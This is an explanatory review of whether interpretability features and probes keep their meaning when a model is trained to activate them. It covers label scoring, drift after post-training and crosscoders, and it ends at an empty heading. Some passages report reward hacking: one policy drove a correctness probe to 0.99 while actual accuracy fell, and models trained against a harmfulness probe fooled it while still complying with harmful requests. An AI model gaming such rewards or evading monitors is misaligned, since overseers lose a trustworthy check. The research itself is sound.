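# Does a feature keep its meaning after a policy is trained to activate it?

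## What it means for a feature to keep its meaning

A feature is a pattern in a neural network's internal numbers that researchers take to represent a concept, such as "this sentence is in French" or "the answer is correct". Most work on features tries to understand models or monitor them for bad behaviour. In the last few years, some researchers have also used features in training, by rewarding or penalising a model for producing the pattern. Rewarding the pattern strengthens whatever produces it, even when the concept is absent, so a name that described the pattern before training may not describe it afterwards.

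### Activations, directions and labels

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and outputs a probability for every possible next token. To do this, it passes the text through a stack of layers (26 in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google), each of which computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Much of the research in this field relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of activations. If *h* is the list of activations and *w* is a feature's direction, the dot product *w·h*, plus a constant, estimates how strongly the feature is present.

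The running example is a direction whose reading tends to be high when the model's answer to a question is right. Its label is "the answer is correct". A label is a plain-language description that people attach to a direction, while the network itself contains only the numbers.

One way to get such a direction is to fit a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces knowledge from training data to model outputs, gives a typical recipe. The researcher pairs each question with one correct answer and one incorrect answer, preferably a mistake the model itself made. The researcher then runs the model on each question and answer, records the activations at the last token in every layer, and fits one logistic regression per layer to predict whether the answer is correct. The layer whose classifier does best on held-out questions is kept. Probes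 of this general kind can be accurate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that used layer 12 of Llama-3-8B to tell true statements from unambiguous falsehoods 94% of the time.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds directions without labelled examples. It is a second network that converts *h* into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs *h* from that list. Its training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for each nonzero entry. Each entry adds its own direction to the reconstruction, and each of those directions is a candidate feature. A person or another language model then reads texts on which the feature fires and writes a label describing what they have in common. An auto-interpretation score measures how well that label predicts where else the feature fires.

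A probe is fitted to find a direction for a chosen concept, whereas an SAE feature is a direction that is found first and described afterwards. With either method, more than one label may fit the same data. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that the standard way of computing a correctness direction picks up "answer-ness", or whether a stretch of text is an answer, and separates right from wrong far less well than a direction built to target correct answers. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) fitted probes on activations from after a model has read a question but before it writes anything. The probes predicted whether the coming answer would be right, but their scores also correlated strongly with replies of "I don't know", so the same direction captures confidence. Confidence is therefore a possible confound,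 something that accompanies the concept in the data and also makes the feature fire. As long as confidence and correctness occur together, the data fit both labels, but training can change one without the other.

### Precision, recall and AUROC

Suppose a model gives ten answers, four right and six wrong. The feature's activation is 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 on the right answers, and 0.7, 0.55, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 on the wrong ones. If we count the feature as firing above 0.5, it fires on five answers. Three of those five are right, so its precision is 0.6. It fires on three of the four right answers, so its recall is 0.75.

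AUROC doesn't use a threshold. It is the fraction of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher reading. Here that is 20 of 24 pairs, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0.

Precision can mislead because it depends on how common the concept is. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for SAE features in Gemma-2-2B that predict whether the model will solve a Python problem. Their best "correct" feature had a recall of 0.828 and a precision of 0.362, but the model solved only about 30% of the problems, so a feature that fired on every problem would have had a precision of about 0.30. They recommend their "incorrect" feature as an error alarm. It had a recall of 0.985 and a precision of 0.703, while a feature that always fired would have had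 a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.70. AUROC, which is around 0.6 for both features, is a fairer summary.

Tahimic and Cheng attribute the weakness of the "correct" feature to formatting, saying that it activates on tidy code even when the code is wrong. They may be right, but they measured the feature at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and their evidence is that the feature raises the probability of formatting tokens.

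### The policy, and two places to read a feature

A policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs given a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates several outputs for a prompt, a reward function gives each one a score, and an update to the network's weights makes the higher-scoring outputs more probable. Over many rounds, the policy moves towards whatever the reward function scores highly. The reward usually comes from a program that checks the answer or from a separate model trained on human judgements. Here, the reward is the activation of a feature, such as "the answer is correct", measured on each output.

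Most set-ups also include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from the original model's. For a single choice, it is the sum of *p* log(*p*/*q*) over the options, where *p* is the policy's probability and *q* the original's. If the original model was split evenly between "yes" and "no", the penalty is 0.02 for a policy at 60/40 and 0.37 for one at 90/10. The penalty discourages large changes in what the policy writes, but it does not directly limit the activations. Two networks can produce the same probabilities from different activations, so a small KL penalty does not guarantee that a direction still means what it did in the original model.

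One can read the feature in the policy or in a frozen copy of the original model, which is never updated. For a prompt *x* and an output *y*, the score in the policy is *w·h*(*x*, *y*), with *h* computed by the current weights. Every update changes those weights, so training can raise the score by changing the text or by changing the activations that the same text produces. In the frozen copy, the activations for a given text stay the same, so training can raise the score only by changing the text. Using a frozen copy therefore prevents the reading itself from shifting, but the policy can still find text that scores high without having the property the feature is meant to measure.

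In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) applied their probes for well-handled factual errors to the original model's activations while training a different set of weights. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) applies its probe to the model being trained. Its training procedure computes how each weight affects the probe's reading and adjusts the weights accordingly, rather than using the reading only as a score. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, took an intermediate approach. They read the reward in what they call a frozen reference model, but reloaded that model from the latest version of the policy every round, so the reading stayed fixed within a round but could change from one round to the next.

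The word "frozen" also appears in "frozen probe", where it means only that *w* is fixed. If the probe reads the policy, *h* can still change.

### Five tests

"The feature kept its meaning" can be true in one sense and false in another, so it helps to split the claim into five.

1. The label test: on ordinary text, someone who has only the label can still predict where the feature fires.
2. The firing test: when the feature fires on the trained policy's own outputs, the concept is present. This is precision, measured on-policy (on text that the policy as it now stands has produced).
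3. The old-direction test: the original *w*, applied to the trained model's activations, still ranks cases with the concept above cases without it.
4. The new-probe test: a probe fitted afresh on the trained model's activations can find the concept.
5. The steering test: adding a multiple of the direction to the activations changes behaviour in the way the label suggests.

With a frozen copy, training cannot change the result of the label test, because ordinary text gets exactly the same readings as before. The feature could still fail the firing test.

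The split has some support in philosophy. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to do its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. The new-probe test is close to the first criterion and the steering test to the second. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the third, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. The third criterion is still useful here because it allows a feature to be wrong occasionally without meaning something else. If a feature labeled "the answer is correct" fires on one wrong answer, that is an error, but if it fires on most wrong answers, the label is probably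 wrong. Because no sharp line separates the two cases, the firing test has to measure a rate.

In Yeung and Ramaswamy's experiment, the tests gave very different results for a probe with almost the same label as the running example. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on arithmetic puzzles in which it must combine a few given numbers to reach a target, and a program checked the answers. On the trained model, a correctness probe fitted before training had an AUROC of 0.953 and a new one fitted afterwards had 0.982, so the old-direction test and the new-probe test both passed comfortably. Then, in 97 cases, they pushed the activations along the new probe's direction at the end of the model's reasoning and compared the result with a push in a random direction. Accuracy was between 7 points lower and 2 points higher than under the random push, depending on the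 strength of the push, so the steering test failed.

All of that happened before the policy was rewarded for the probe's reading. Once that reading became the only reward, its average rose to 0.99, while the checker's average score fell from 0.57 to 0.32. The firing test had failed, a clear example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise for it.

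The old-direction and new-probe tests can also give different results. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes*, models trained against a frozen harmfulness probe soon produced activations that the probe scored as safe, but they kept complying with harmful requests. Probes fitted from scratch still identified the harmful answers, so the information was still in the network, but the old direction no longer detected it. Wehner and Fritz (2025) routinely report both measurements in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, along with a third for probes fitted before training but not used in it.

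A failed new-probe test is harder to interpret than a passed one, because the result depends on the kind of probe. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe predicted the success of one reasoning model with an AUROC of only 0.64, while a probe with one hidden layer reached 0.76 on the same model. A linear probe may fail only because the model no longer represents the concept linearly. A new probe that succeeds may be detecting a confound, as the old one may have been.

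The evidence on SAE features comes mostly from models that were not trained against those features, but it also shows that detecting an outcome is different from controlling it. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, studied two small Gemma 3 models on eight multiple-choice datasets. Classifiers built on SAE features distinguished wrong answers from right ones with a mean AUROC of 0.715. The team then screened out the features most entangled with prompt format, answer order and similar factors, and edited the remaining features one at a time. Edits over the question or the answer options turned a wrong answer into a right one 0.189% of the time, a tiny effect but a real difference from the 0.058% for randomly chosen features.

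A good label is also weak evidence that a feature will steer well. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared 90 SAEs and found a rank correlation of about 0.30 between how well labels predicted firing and how well the features steered. In a random pair of these SAEs, the one with better labels also steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) offers a likely reason. Some features mainly respond to the input and others mainly affect the output, but a label written from the texts on which a feature fires describes only what the feature responds to.

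Even a feature that affects the output may not do what its label suggests. Tahimic and Cheng had to choose a separate SAE feature for steering towards correct code. Steering with it repaired 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the right ones. At a pass rate of about 30%, that is roughly three programs repaired and four broken per hundred. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights broke 84% of the right programs, compared with 19% for a control direction. The model therefore depends on that direction to write working code, but adding more of it does not make the code more correct overall.

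## How a feature's label is written and scored

A sparse autoencoder produces thousands or even millions of unlabeled directions, whereas researchers choose a probe's label before training it. People can't work out by hand what that many directions respond to, so language models write most of the labels and other language models grade them. Researchers apply the same methods to neurons, the individual units of a network and the simplest candidates for features.

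### Writing a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe how the team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and showed GPT-4 the 20 on which a neuron fired most strongly. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the method to SAE features. Their procedure has four steps:

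1. Run the model on a large body of text (10 million tokens in their case) and record where each feature fires.
2. For each feature, choose 40 short passages on which it fires, mark the tokens responsible and list the strength of each activation.
3. Ask a language model, the explainer, to describe what the marked tokens have in common. Its answer is the label.
4. Give another language model the label and some new passages, without the activations. It predicts where the feature fires, and the score measures how often it is right.

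The labels vary greatly in how specific they are. One reads "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" and scored 0.95 on the team's main test. Another begins "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects" and scored 0.70. To reduce this vagueness, *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses a small structured language for labels instead of free prose. The resulting labels are about as accurate as ordinary ones, and shorter and more consistent.

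### Correlation between simulated and real activations

For the fourth step, Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 a label and a text and asked it to guess the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the guesses *s* and the real activations *a*:

*r* = Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*aᵢ* − *ā*) / √[Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)² × Σ(*aᵢ* − *ā*)²]

Here *s̄* and *ā* are averages over all the tokens. The score is 1 if the guesses rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Multiplying every guess by ten doesn't change the score, so a label can score 1 without predicting how large the activations are.

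EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, uses the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the test text consists of the phrases "don't stop", "won't stop" and "bus stop", and the real activations on the six words are 0, 8, 0, 6, 0 and 0. The simulating model guesses 10 wherever the label applies and 0 elsewhere. Three possible labels then score as follows:

| Label | Score on all three phrases | Score without "bus stop" |
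|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The first label is too broad, but it scores as well as the correct one unless the test includes "bus stop". In practice, neurons fire so rarely that a random sample of text may contain hardly any activations, so Bills and colleagues also reported scores on a mixture of random passages and the passages with the strongest activations. The more a test relies on the passages with the strongest activations, the less it penalises a label for being too broad.

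Most of the labels in OpenAI's published work scored badly. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a label that scored at least 0.8.

The team also tried fitting the feature to the label. They started from random directions in layer 10, had GPT-4 label each one, adjusted the direction to correlate better with the simulated activations, and repeated the process. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the average score reached 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The label and the direction matched because the team kept adjusting one to the other. When a developer trains a policy on a feature's activation, the training doesn't use the label, so nothing keeps the two matched.

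### Accuracy at predicting which texts fire

An SAE feature is zero almost everywhere, so a label mainly has to predict whether the feature fires at all. Paulo and colleagues therefore treat the label as a yes-or-no classifier. In their "detection" test, a judge model reads a passage and uses the label to decide whether the feature fires anywhere in it. In "fuzzing", some tokens are marked, and the judge decides whether those are the tokens on which the feature fires. A label that names the right words but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

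Detection and fuzzing are much cheaper than simulation. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, detection costs about $588 per 100,000 features, while the cheapest form of simulation costs about $3,600. Detection and fuzzing scores also match human grades about as well as simulation scores do. When human raters graded 81 labels, the rank correlation with their grades was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

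Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, built a version of detection into what is now the standard set of benchmarks for SAEs. For *M* test passages, the score is

accuracy = (1/*M*) Σ 1[*ŷₘ* = *yₘ*]

where *yₘ* is 1 if the feature fires in passage *m* and 0 if it doesn't, *ŷₘ* is the judge's prediction, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a miss.

How good an accuracy score is depends on the mix of passages. Wang and colleagues used 14 passages per feature: the two with the strongest activations, two more drawn with a preference for strong activations, and ten drawn at random. Suppose the "stop" feature fires in the first four and in none of the random ten. A judge using the correct label gets all 14 right. A judge using the broad label does too, unless one of the random passages contains a phrase like "bus stop", which lowers the score to 13, or 0.93. A judge who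 ignores the label and always answers "no" gets 10, or 0.71. With equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages, that judge would get 0.50. A score of 0.75 is therefore barely better than always answering "no" on Wang and colleagues' mix, but moderately good on an equal one.

### What the test passages leave out

The first gap is that a label may not describe a feature's weak activations. Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from a feature's strongest examples with labels written from its whole range, and tested both on passages from every tenth of that range. The labels based on the strongest examples were concise and rarely applied to passages where the feature was inactive, but they missed many of the weaker activations. Labels based on the whole range covered more but were sometimes too broad to be informative. The mix Wang and colleagues used contains few weak activations,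 so a label can score well there while describing only the strongest ones. A reward that grows with the activation encourages increases over the whole range, including the part the label describes worst.

The second gap is that a label is based on a sample of text, which may not include everything that activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in a large SAE for Gemma 2 9B never fired in their 10 million tokens of general text. In a sample closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, wrote prompts designed to activate 1,850 features of Gemma-2 2B that a public database lists as dead, meaning that they had never fired. They succeeded with 62% of the features from the residual stream (the running total that each layer reads and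 adds to) and 9% of those from inside the layers. In most of these cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough. A feature that does fire in the sample can likewise have other triggers that its label leaves out. OpenAI similarly warned that even its high-scoring labels might do very poorly on unfamiliar text because they describe only a correlation.

Karvonen and colleagues describe a third gap, which they call feature absorption. Training penalises an SAE for every active feature, so when one concept implies another, the SAE can reduce the penalty by using only the narrower feature to represent both. A feature for "starts with S" might then fire on 95% of words that start with S but not on an arbitrary 5%. The label would still predict nearly everything in a 14-passage test, because it would be wrong only on the missing words, and a few random passages may not contain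 any of them.

### Labels based on a feature's effects

All of these scores concern what makes a feature fire. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also label features by what they do to the model's output, in two ways. The first multiplies the feature's direction *v* by the matrix *W* that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every possible token:

token scores = *W* · LayerNorm(*v*)

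LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before this step. In the first method, the explainer writes a label from the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. The second method sets the feature to a high value while the model processes random passages, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most.

To test such a label, the team has the model continue openings such as "I think" while they hold the feature at a high value. They do the same with two other features chosen at random. A judge then sees the label and the three sets of continuations and picks the set that best matches the label, so a random guess is right a third of the time. For comparison, the team runs an input test, in which a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five.

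Labels written from activating texts generally did better on the input test, and labels written from effects did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Labels written from both sources usually did best on both tests. For example, one feature fires on text about business and competition and promotes words about war. Neither half is a good label alone, but together they describe phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

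The team also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 SAE features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the effect-based label was a more general version of the other label. For another 23%, the labels described different but complementary aspects of the feature, and for 13% they had no clear relation.

Paulo and colleagues also found that a feature can have a describable effect on the output even when its input-based label scores poorly. One feature of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but its input-based label scored only 0.6 on detection. Across the features they tested, those with lower fuzzing scores tended to have effects that were slightly easier to describe. Wang and colleagues found a weak link between label quality and steering across their 90 SAEs, but found none when they kept only the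 features that most influenced the output.

When a feature is used as a reward, its input-based label describes what the policy is rewarded for. If the developer measures the feature in the policy's own activations, the feature's effects on the output matter too, because training can then raise the activation directly, and the policy may start to write more of whatever that activation promotes.

### Labels for partly random autoencoders

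In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a good label means that the SAE discovered the feature in the model. They did this by preventing parts of an SAE from learning. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. They trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and labelled 200 random features from each. They tested every label on 50 passages where the feature fired and 50 where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

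In one version, every decoder direction started at random and had to stay within about 37 degrees of its starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). The team calculated that there was effectively no chance that any of the 73,728 random directions started that close to a given concept's direction. The labels still scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE.

That result is less damaging to the labels than it looks, because the score depends only on when a feature fires, and in this version the encoder was free to learn. Chanin (2026) reports in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that shuffling the decoder directions of an ordinary SAE, so that each feature had some other feature's direction, left the average score at 0.790. A good label is therefore no evidence that the decoder direction, which people use for steering, has anything to do with the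 concept.

The random-encoder control is more relevant to a reward, because the reward is computed from the activation, which the encoder produces. Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder's directions at random and let the SAE learn only the firing thresholds and the decoder. About 30% of the features still scored above 0.7. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90, so learning clearly helps. But if the 200 features scored were typical, the random encoder contained some 22,000 with a score above 0.7, and anyone searching it would find plenty of features with plausible labels. Some of these may be good detectors. A random direction can happen to respond to words about kindness, for example, and its label would then correctly predict which new text activates it, whether or not the model uses that direction for anything.

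Korznikov and colleagues ran each label test only once, and they present their results as a criticism of the scores rather than of SAEs. They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, a few much more common than the rest. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while explaining 71% of the variance. An SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its features differ from those that produced the activations.

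### Noise in the scores

Chanin measured how much SAEBench's label score varies between runs on the same SAE. Five runs, each with 1,000 randomly chosen features, had a mean score of 0.839 and a standard deviation of 0.004. If two SAEs are scored once each, their scores would need to differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be statistically significant (2.78 × √2 × 0.004, where 2.78 is the usual 95% threshold when the noise is estimated from five runs). With 200 features per run, the standard deviation rose to 0.010. Korznikov and colleagues also used 200 features per SAE, although with more passages per feature, so the difference they found between 0.88 and 0.90 may be partly or entirely noise.

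Chanin also replaced the SAE's weights with random ones and adjusted the threshold so that the usual number of features fired. The average score fell from 0.790 to 0.694, about what a judge would get by always answering "no" in a test where the feature fires on four of 14 passages. Most of the 0.790 therefore does not reflect the quality of the labels.

The score is also poor at ranking SAEs. Chanin trained four deliberately different SAEs and scored them repeatedly during training. The differences between the SAEs were only 1.8 times as large as the fluctuations from one checkpoint to the next, compared with 14.2 times for reconstruction error. For metrics in this range, Chanin calls choosing a winner from a single checkpoint "roughly a coin flip". That seems too harsh for the best and worst of the four, but fair for SAEs with similar scores. Chanin checked some other benchmarks against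 known features, but he could not do this for the label score because his artificial data contain no text for a label to describe. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) avoids using a judge by comparing a feature's behaviour on pairs of contrasting stories. Its results have a rank correlation of more than 0.70 with SAEBench's, which suggests that the judge's quirks are not the main influence on the rankings.

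These figures are averages over hundreds of features, but a developer choosing a reward cares about one. If that feature's label is right on 12 of 14 passages, its score is 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.57 to 0.98. Testing a few hundred passages would narrow that interval with little extra work.

### What a high score supports

Suppose a feature is labeled "the answer is correct", and a researcher tests the label on 100 answers, 50 of which activate the feature. Of those 50, 45 are right and 5 are wrong, and all sound confident. Of the other 50, 5 are right and 45 are wrong, and all sound hesitant. A judge who applied the label perfectly would score 0.90, as high as the average for Korznikov and colleagues' fully trained SAE. The label "the answer sounds confident" would score 1.00, but the researcher would learn this only if they thought to test it.

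The score of 0.90 justifies predicting that, on similar answers from the same model, the feature will usually fire when the answer is right and not fire when it is wrong. This makes the feature useful for exploring the model or for flagging doubtful answers to familiar questions. The score doesn't show that the feature distinguishes right answers from confident wrong ones, and the feature fired on all five confident wrong answers in the sample.

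The problem is worse with a real judge, which has to decide which answers are correct. On hard questions it may rely on how convincing an answer sounds, and the label "the answer is correct" could then get the higher score even if the feature detects only confidence.

To settle the question, the researcher needs confident wrong answers and hesitant right ones, and may have to write them, because more passages of the same kind would not help. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, automate this kind of check with an AI agent that proposes competing labels and writes prompts to tell them apart. The agent's labels were better than those written in a single attempt. In the example, confident wrong answers make up only a tenth of the cases in which the feature fires, so they barely affect the score. A policy rewarded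 for activating the feature could make them far more common, since sounding confident is often easier than being right.

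## What ordinary post-training does to features and labels

Any training changes a model's activations, even training that doesn't use a feature. Developers post-train a base model, which has only learned to predict text. They may fine-tune it on example answers, train it on people's preferences between answers, or use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. If a label fits worse after a developer has rewarded its feature, some of the decline may come from changes that any post-training would have caused. We need to know how large those changes are to estimate the effect of the reward.

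### Reusing a base model's SAE on the chat model

In an early test, *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE on a middle layer of Mistral-7B and another on the same layer of its chat version, then swapped them. They replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. The chat model's prediction loss was 1.70 with no SAE, 1.78 with its own SAE, 1.80 with the base model's SAE, and 10.37 with the layer set to zero. However, the base SAE explained less of the variance in the activations (61%, compared with 69%) and needed more active features per token.

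The team excluded tokens with unusually large activations because the swapped SAEs reconstructed them badly. These were fewer than 1% of tokens, mostly start-of-text markers and line breaks. The swap also failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose chat weights are unusually different from its base weights.

Later studies mostly agree. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which introduced Google's open collection of SAEs, reports that SAEs trained on the base model did almost as well as those trained on the chat model when tested on answers written by the Gemma 2 9B chat model. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found the same for Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, at every layer tested except the deepest. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The unexplained share of the variance rose by about 5% when the base model read chats instead of ordinary text,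 and by another 2–3% when the chat model replaced the base model. Most of the increase therefore came from the change of text rather than the change of weights.

These results concern reconstruction, which depends on all the features together. A label describes when one feature fires, and the feature can start firing on different inputs even if reconstruction stays good.

### Different features on the same text

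Galichin and colleagues gave identical text to each base model and its chat version. They looked at the 13–17% or so of tokens on which the two models' activations differed most (a cosine similarity below 0.9, where 1 means the same direction). On these tokens, between 10% and 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. Since their SAEs activate 100 features per token, the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them. The team calls this feature drift. The overlap is presumably higher on the other tokens, where the activations are more alike.

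Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found large changes in SAE readings after very little training. He fine-tuned separate copies of the chat model Gemma 3 1B on different tasks, most with 2,000 examples, and compared each copy with the original on held-out text. After training on logical inference, the raw activations in a late layer had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, but the SAE's readings had a similarity of only 0.557. After training on refusing harmful requests, the figures were 0.980 and 0.707. Early layers changed less.

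A raw similarity of 0.96 is compatible with a large change in the activations. Suppose every activation has a part of length 10 that is the same for all tokens, and a perpendicular part of length 2 that depends on the token. If training turned the second part by 90 degrees, the raw similarity would still be 100/104, or 0.96. An SAE subtracts a constant before computing its features, so its readings can depend mainly on the part that changed. But SAE readings can also exaggerate a change, because a small shift near a feature's threshold turns the feature off completely.

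The effect on a label's score is easy to work out if the test passages stay the same. The judge sees the same label and the same passage, so its prediction doesn't change. Whenever the feature switches on or off, a correct prediction becomes wrong or a wrong one becomes correct. If a label has accuracy *a*, and training flips the feature on a fraction *f* of passages regardless of whether the label was right, the new accuracy is

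*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

A label with an accuracy of 0.90 would drop to 0.82 if a tenth of the passages flipped at random. If the flips happened mostly where the label had been wrong, its accuracy would rise instead.

Neither study measured whether features keep their meaning after training. Chopra looked up existing labels for the features most affected by training and had a language model sort them into categories such as safety, code and reasoning. In every task, some of these features had labels unrelated to the task. He takes this as a sign that fine-tuning disturbs more features than it needs to. He may be right, but his interpretation assumes the old labels are still accurate after training.

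Galichin and colleagues also showed that drift can matter for behaviour. In Gemma-2-2B and its chat version, they ranked features by how much more strongly they fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones. Only 5 of the top 64 were the same in both models. When they combined the chat model's 64 features into a single direction and removed it from that model's activations, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from about 100% to about 10%. Removing a direction built from the base model's top 64 reduced it only to about 70%. However, the chat model saw the requests with its usual chat markers and the base model saw them as plain text, so formatting may explain part of the difference between the two lists.

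### What crosscoders find

A base model's SAE can describe a chat model only in terms of the base model's features. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE that learns one set of features for two models at once. In the version studied by Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, each feature has a single activation, computed from both models' activations on the same text. It has two directions, one for reconstructing each model. Comparing the lengths of the two directions, *d*(base) and *d*(chat), indicates which model uses the feature:

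Δ = ½ × [1 + (‖*d*(chat)‖ − ‖*d*(base)‖) / max(‖*d*(chat)‖, ‖*d*(base)‖)]

Δ is 0.5 if the two directions are equally long and 1 if the base direction has zero length. The team calls a feature "shared" if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6, so the shorter direction is at least 80% as long as the longer one. A feature is "chat-only" if Δ is at least 0.9, which means the base direction is at most a fifth as long as the chat direction.

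The original crosscoders appeared to contain many chat-only features, but Minder and colleagues found that most were artefacts of the training penalty. The penalty grows with the length of each direction, so if a concept is weaker in the base model, training may shrink its base direction to zero even though this makes the reconstruction slightly worse. The crosscoder may also learn a chat-only feature for a concept that other features represent in the base model, because the penalty is no higher than it would be for a shared feature.

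To detect both problems, the team calculated what multiple of a supposedly chat-only feature best fits each model's activations. If the base model's multiple is close to the chat model's, the feature isn't new. They also trained a crosscoder that keeps only the strongest activations in each batch instead of using the length penalty. In this table, a feature counts as false if its multiple for the earlier model (the base model, except in the last two rows) is more than 0.6 times its multiple for the later one.

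| Models compared | New features with the length penalty | New features without it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 (2,132 false) | 134 (1 false) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 (1,210 false) | 97 (13 false) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 (1,071 false) | 17 (2 false) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 (235 false) | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after extended reinforcement learning | 59 (58 false) | 0 |

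The last row is the most relevant to rewards, and the better crosscoder found no new features there. In the first pair, it classified 62,373 of its 73,728 features as shared and only 5 as base-only. This classification compares only the lengths of a feature's two vectors, not their directions. The directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 for 61% of the shared features and differed more for the other 39%.

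The new features in the Gemma chat model are often easy to describe. One fires when the user states something false, and several respond to different kinds of requests that the model should refuse. About 40% fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Features more specific to the chat model were about as easy to label as the others. But these were new labels for new features, so their scores don't measure how accurate old labels remain after post-training.

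A crosscoder of this kind can't test whether old labels still hold, because it gives each feature one activation for both models and so can't record that a feature fires on a passage in one model but not in the other. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to fire in different contexts. Their original crosscoder contained 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only features with nearly the same direction, and about 60% of the pairs fired mainly on different text. These pairs aren't clear evidence that old directions need new labels, because this is the crosscoder with the artefacts, and the better one had no comparable pairs.

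### An old direction with a new effect

Training can also change what a direction does. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model writes something like "Wait" and tries another approach. They used a steering vector rather than a probe or an SAE feature. They computed it by averaging the activations at tokens about 8 to 13 positions before the model backtracked, then subtracting the average over the whole text.

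Researchers ran the same reasoning texts through Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model made from it, and computed a vector from each model. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either vector to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack much more often, but neither vector made the base model backtrack. A label such as "makes the model reconsider" would therefore describe what either vector does in the reasoning model, but not in the base model.

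It is less clear whether the direction also responds to different text after training. In the reasoning model, the base model's vector was active in many contexts and did not reliably coincide with backtracking, so it would be a poor detector. Ward and colleagues suspect that the vector is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. They studied only one reasoning model, and random noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, though much less than the vector did.

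### Preference training through labelled features

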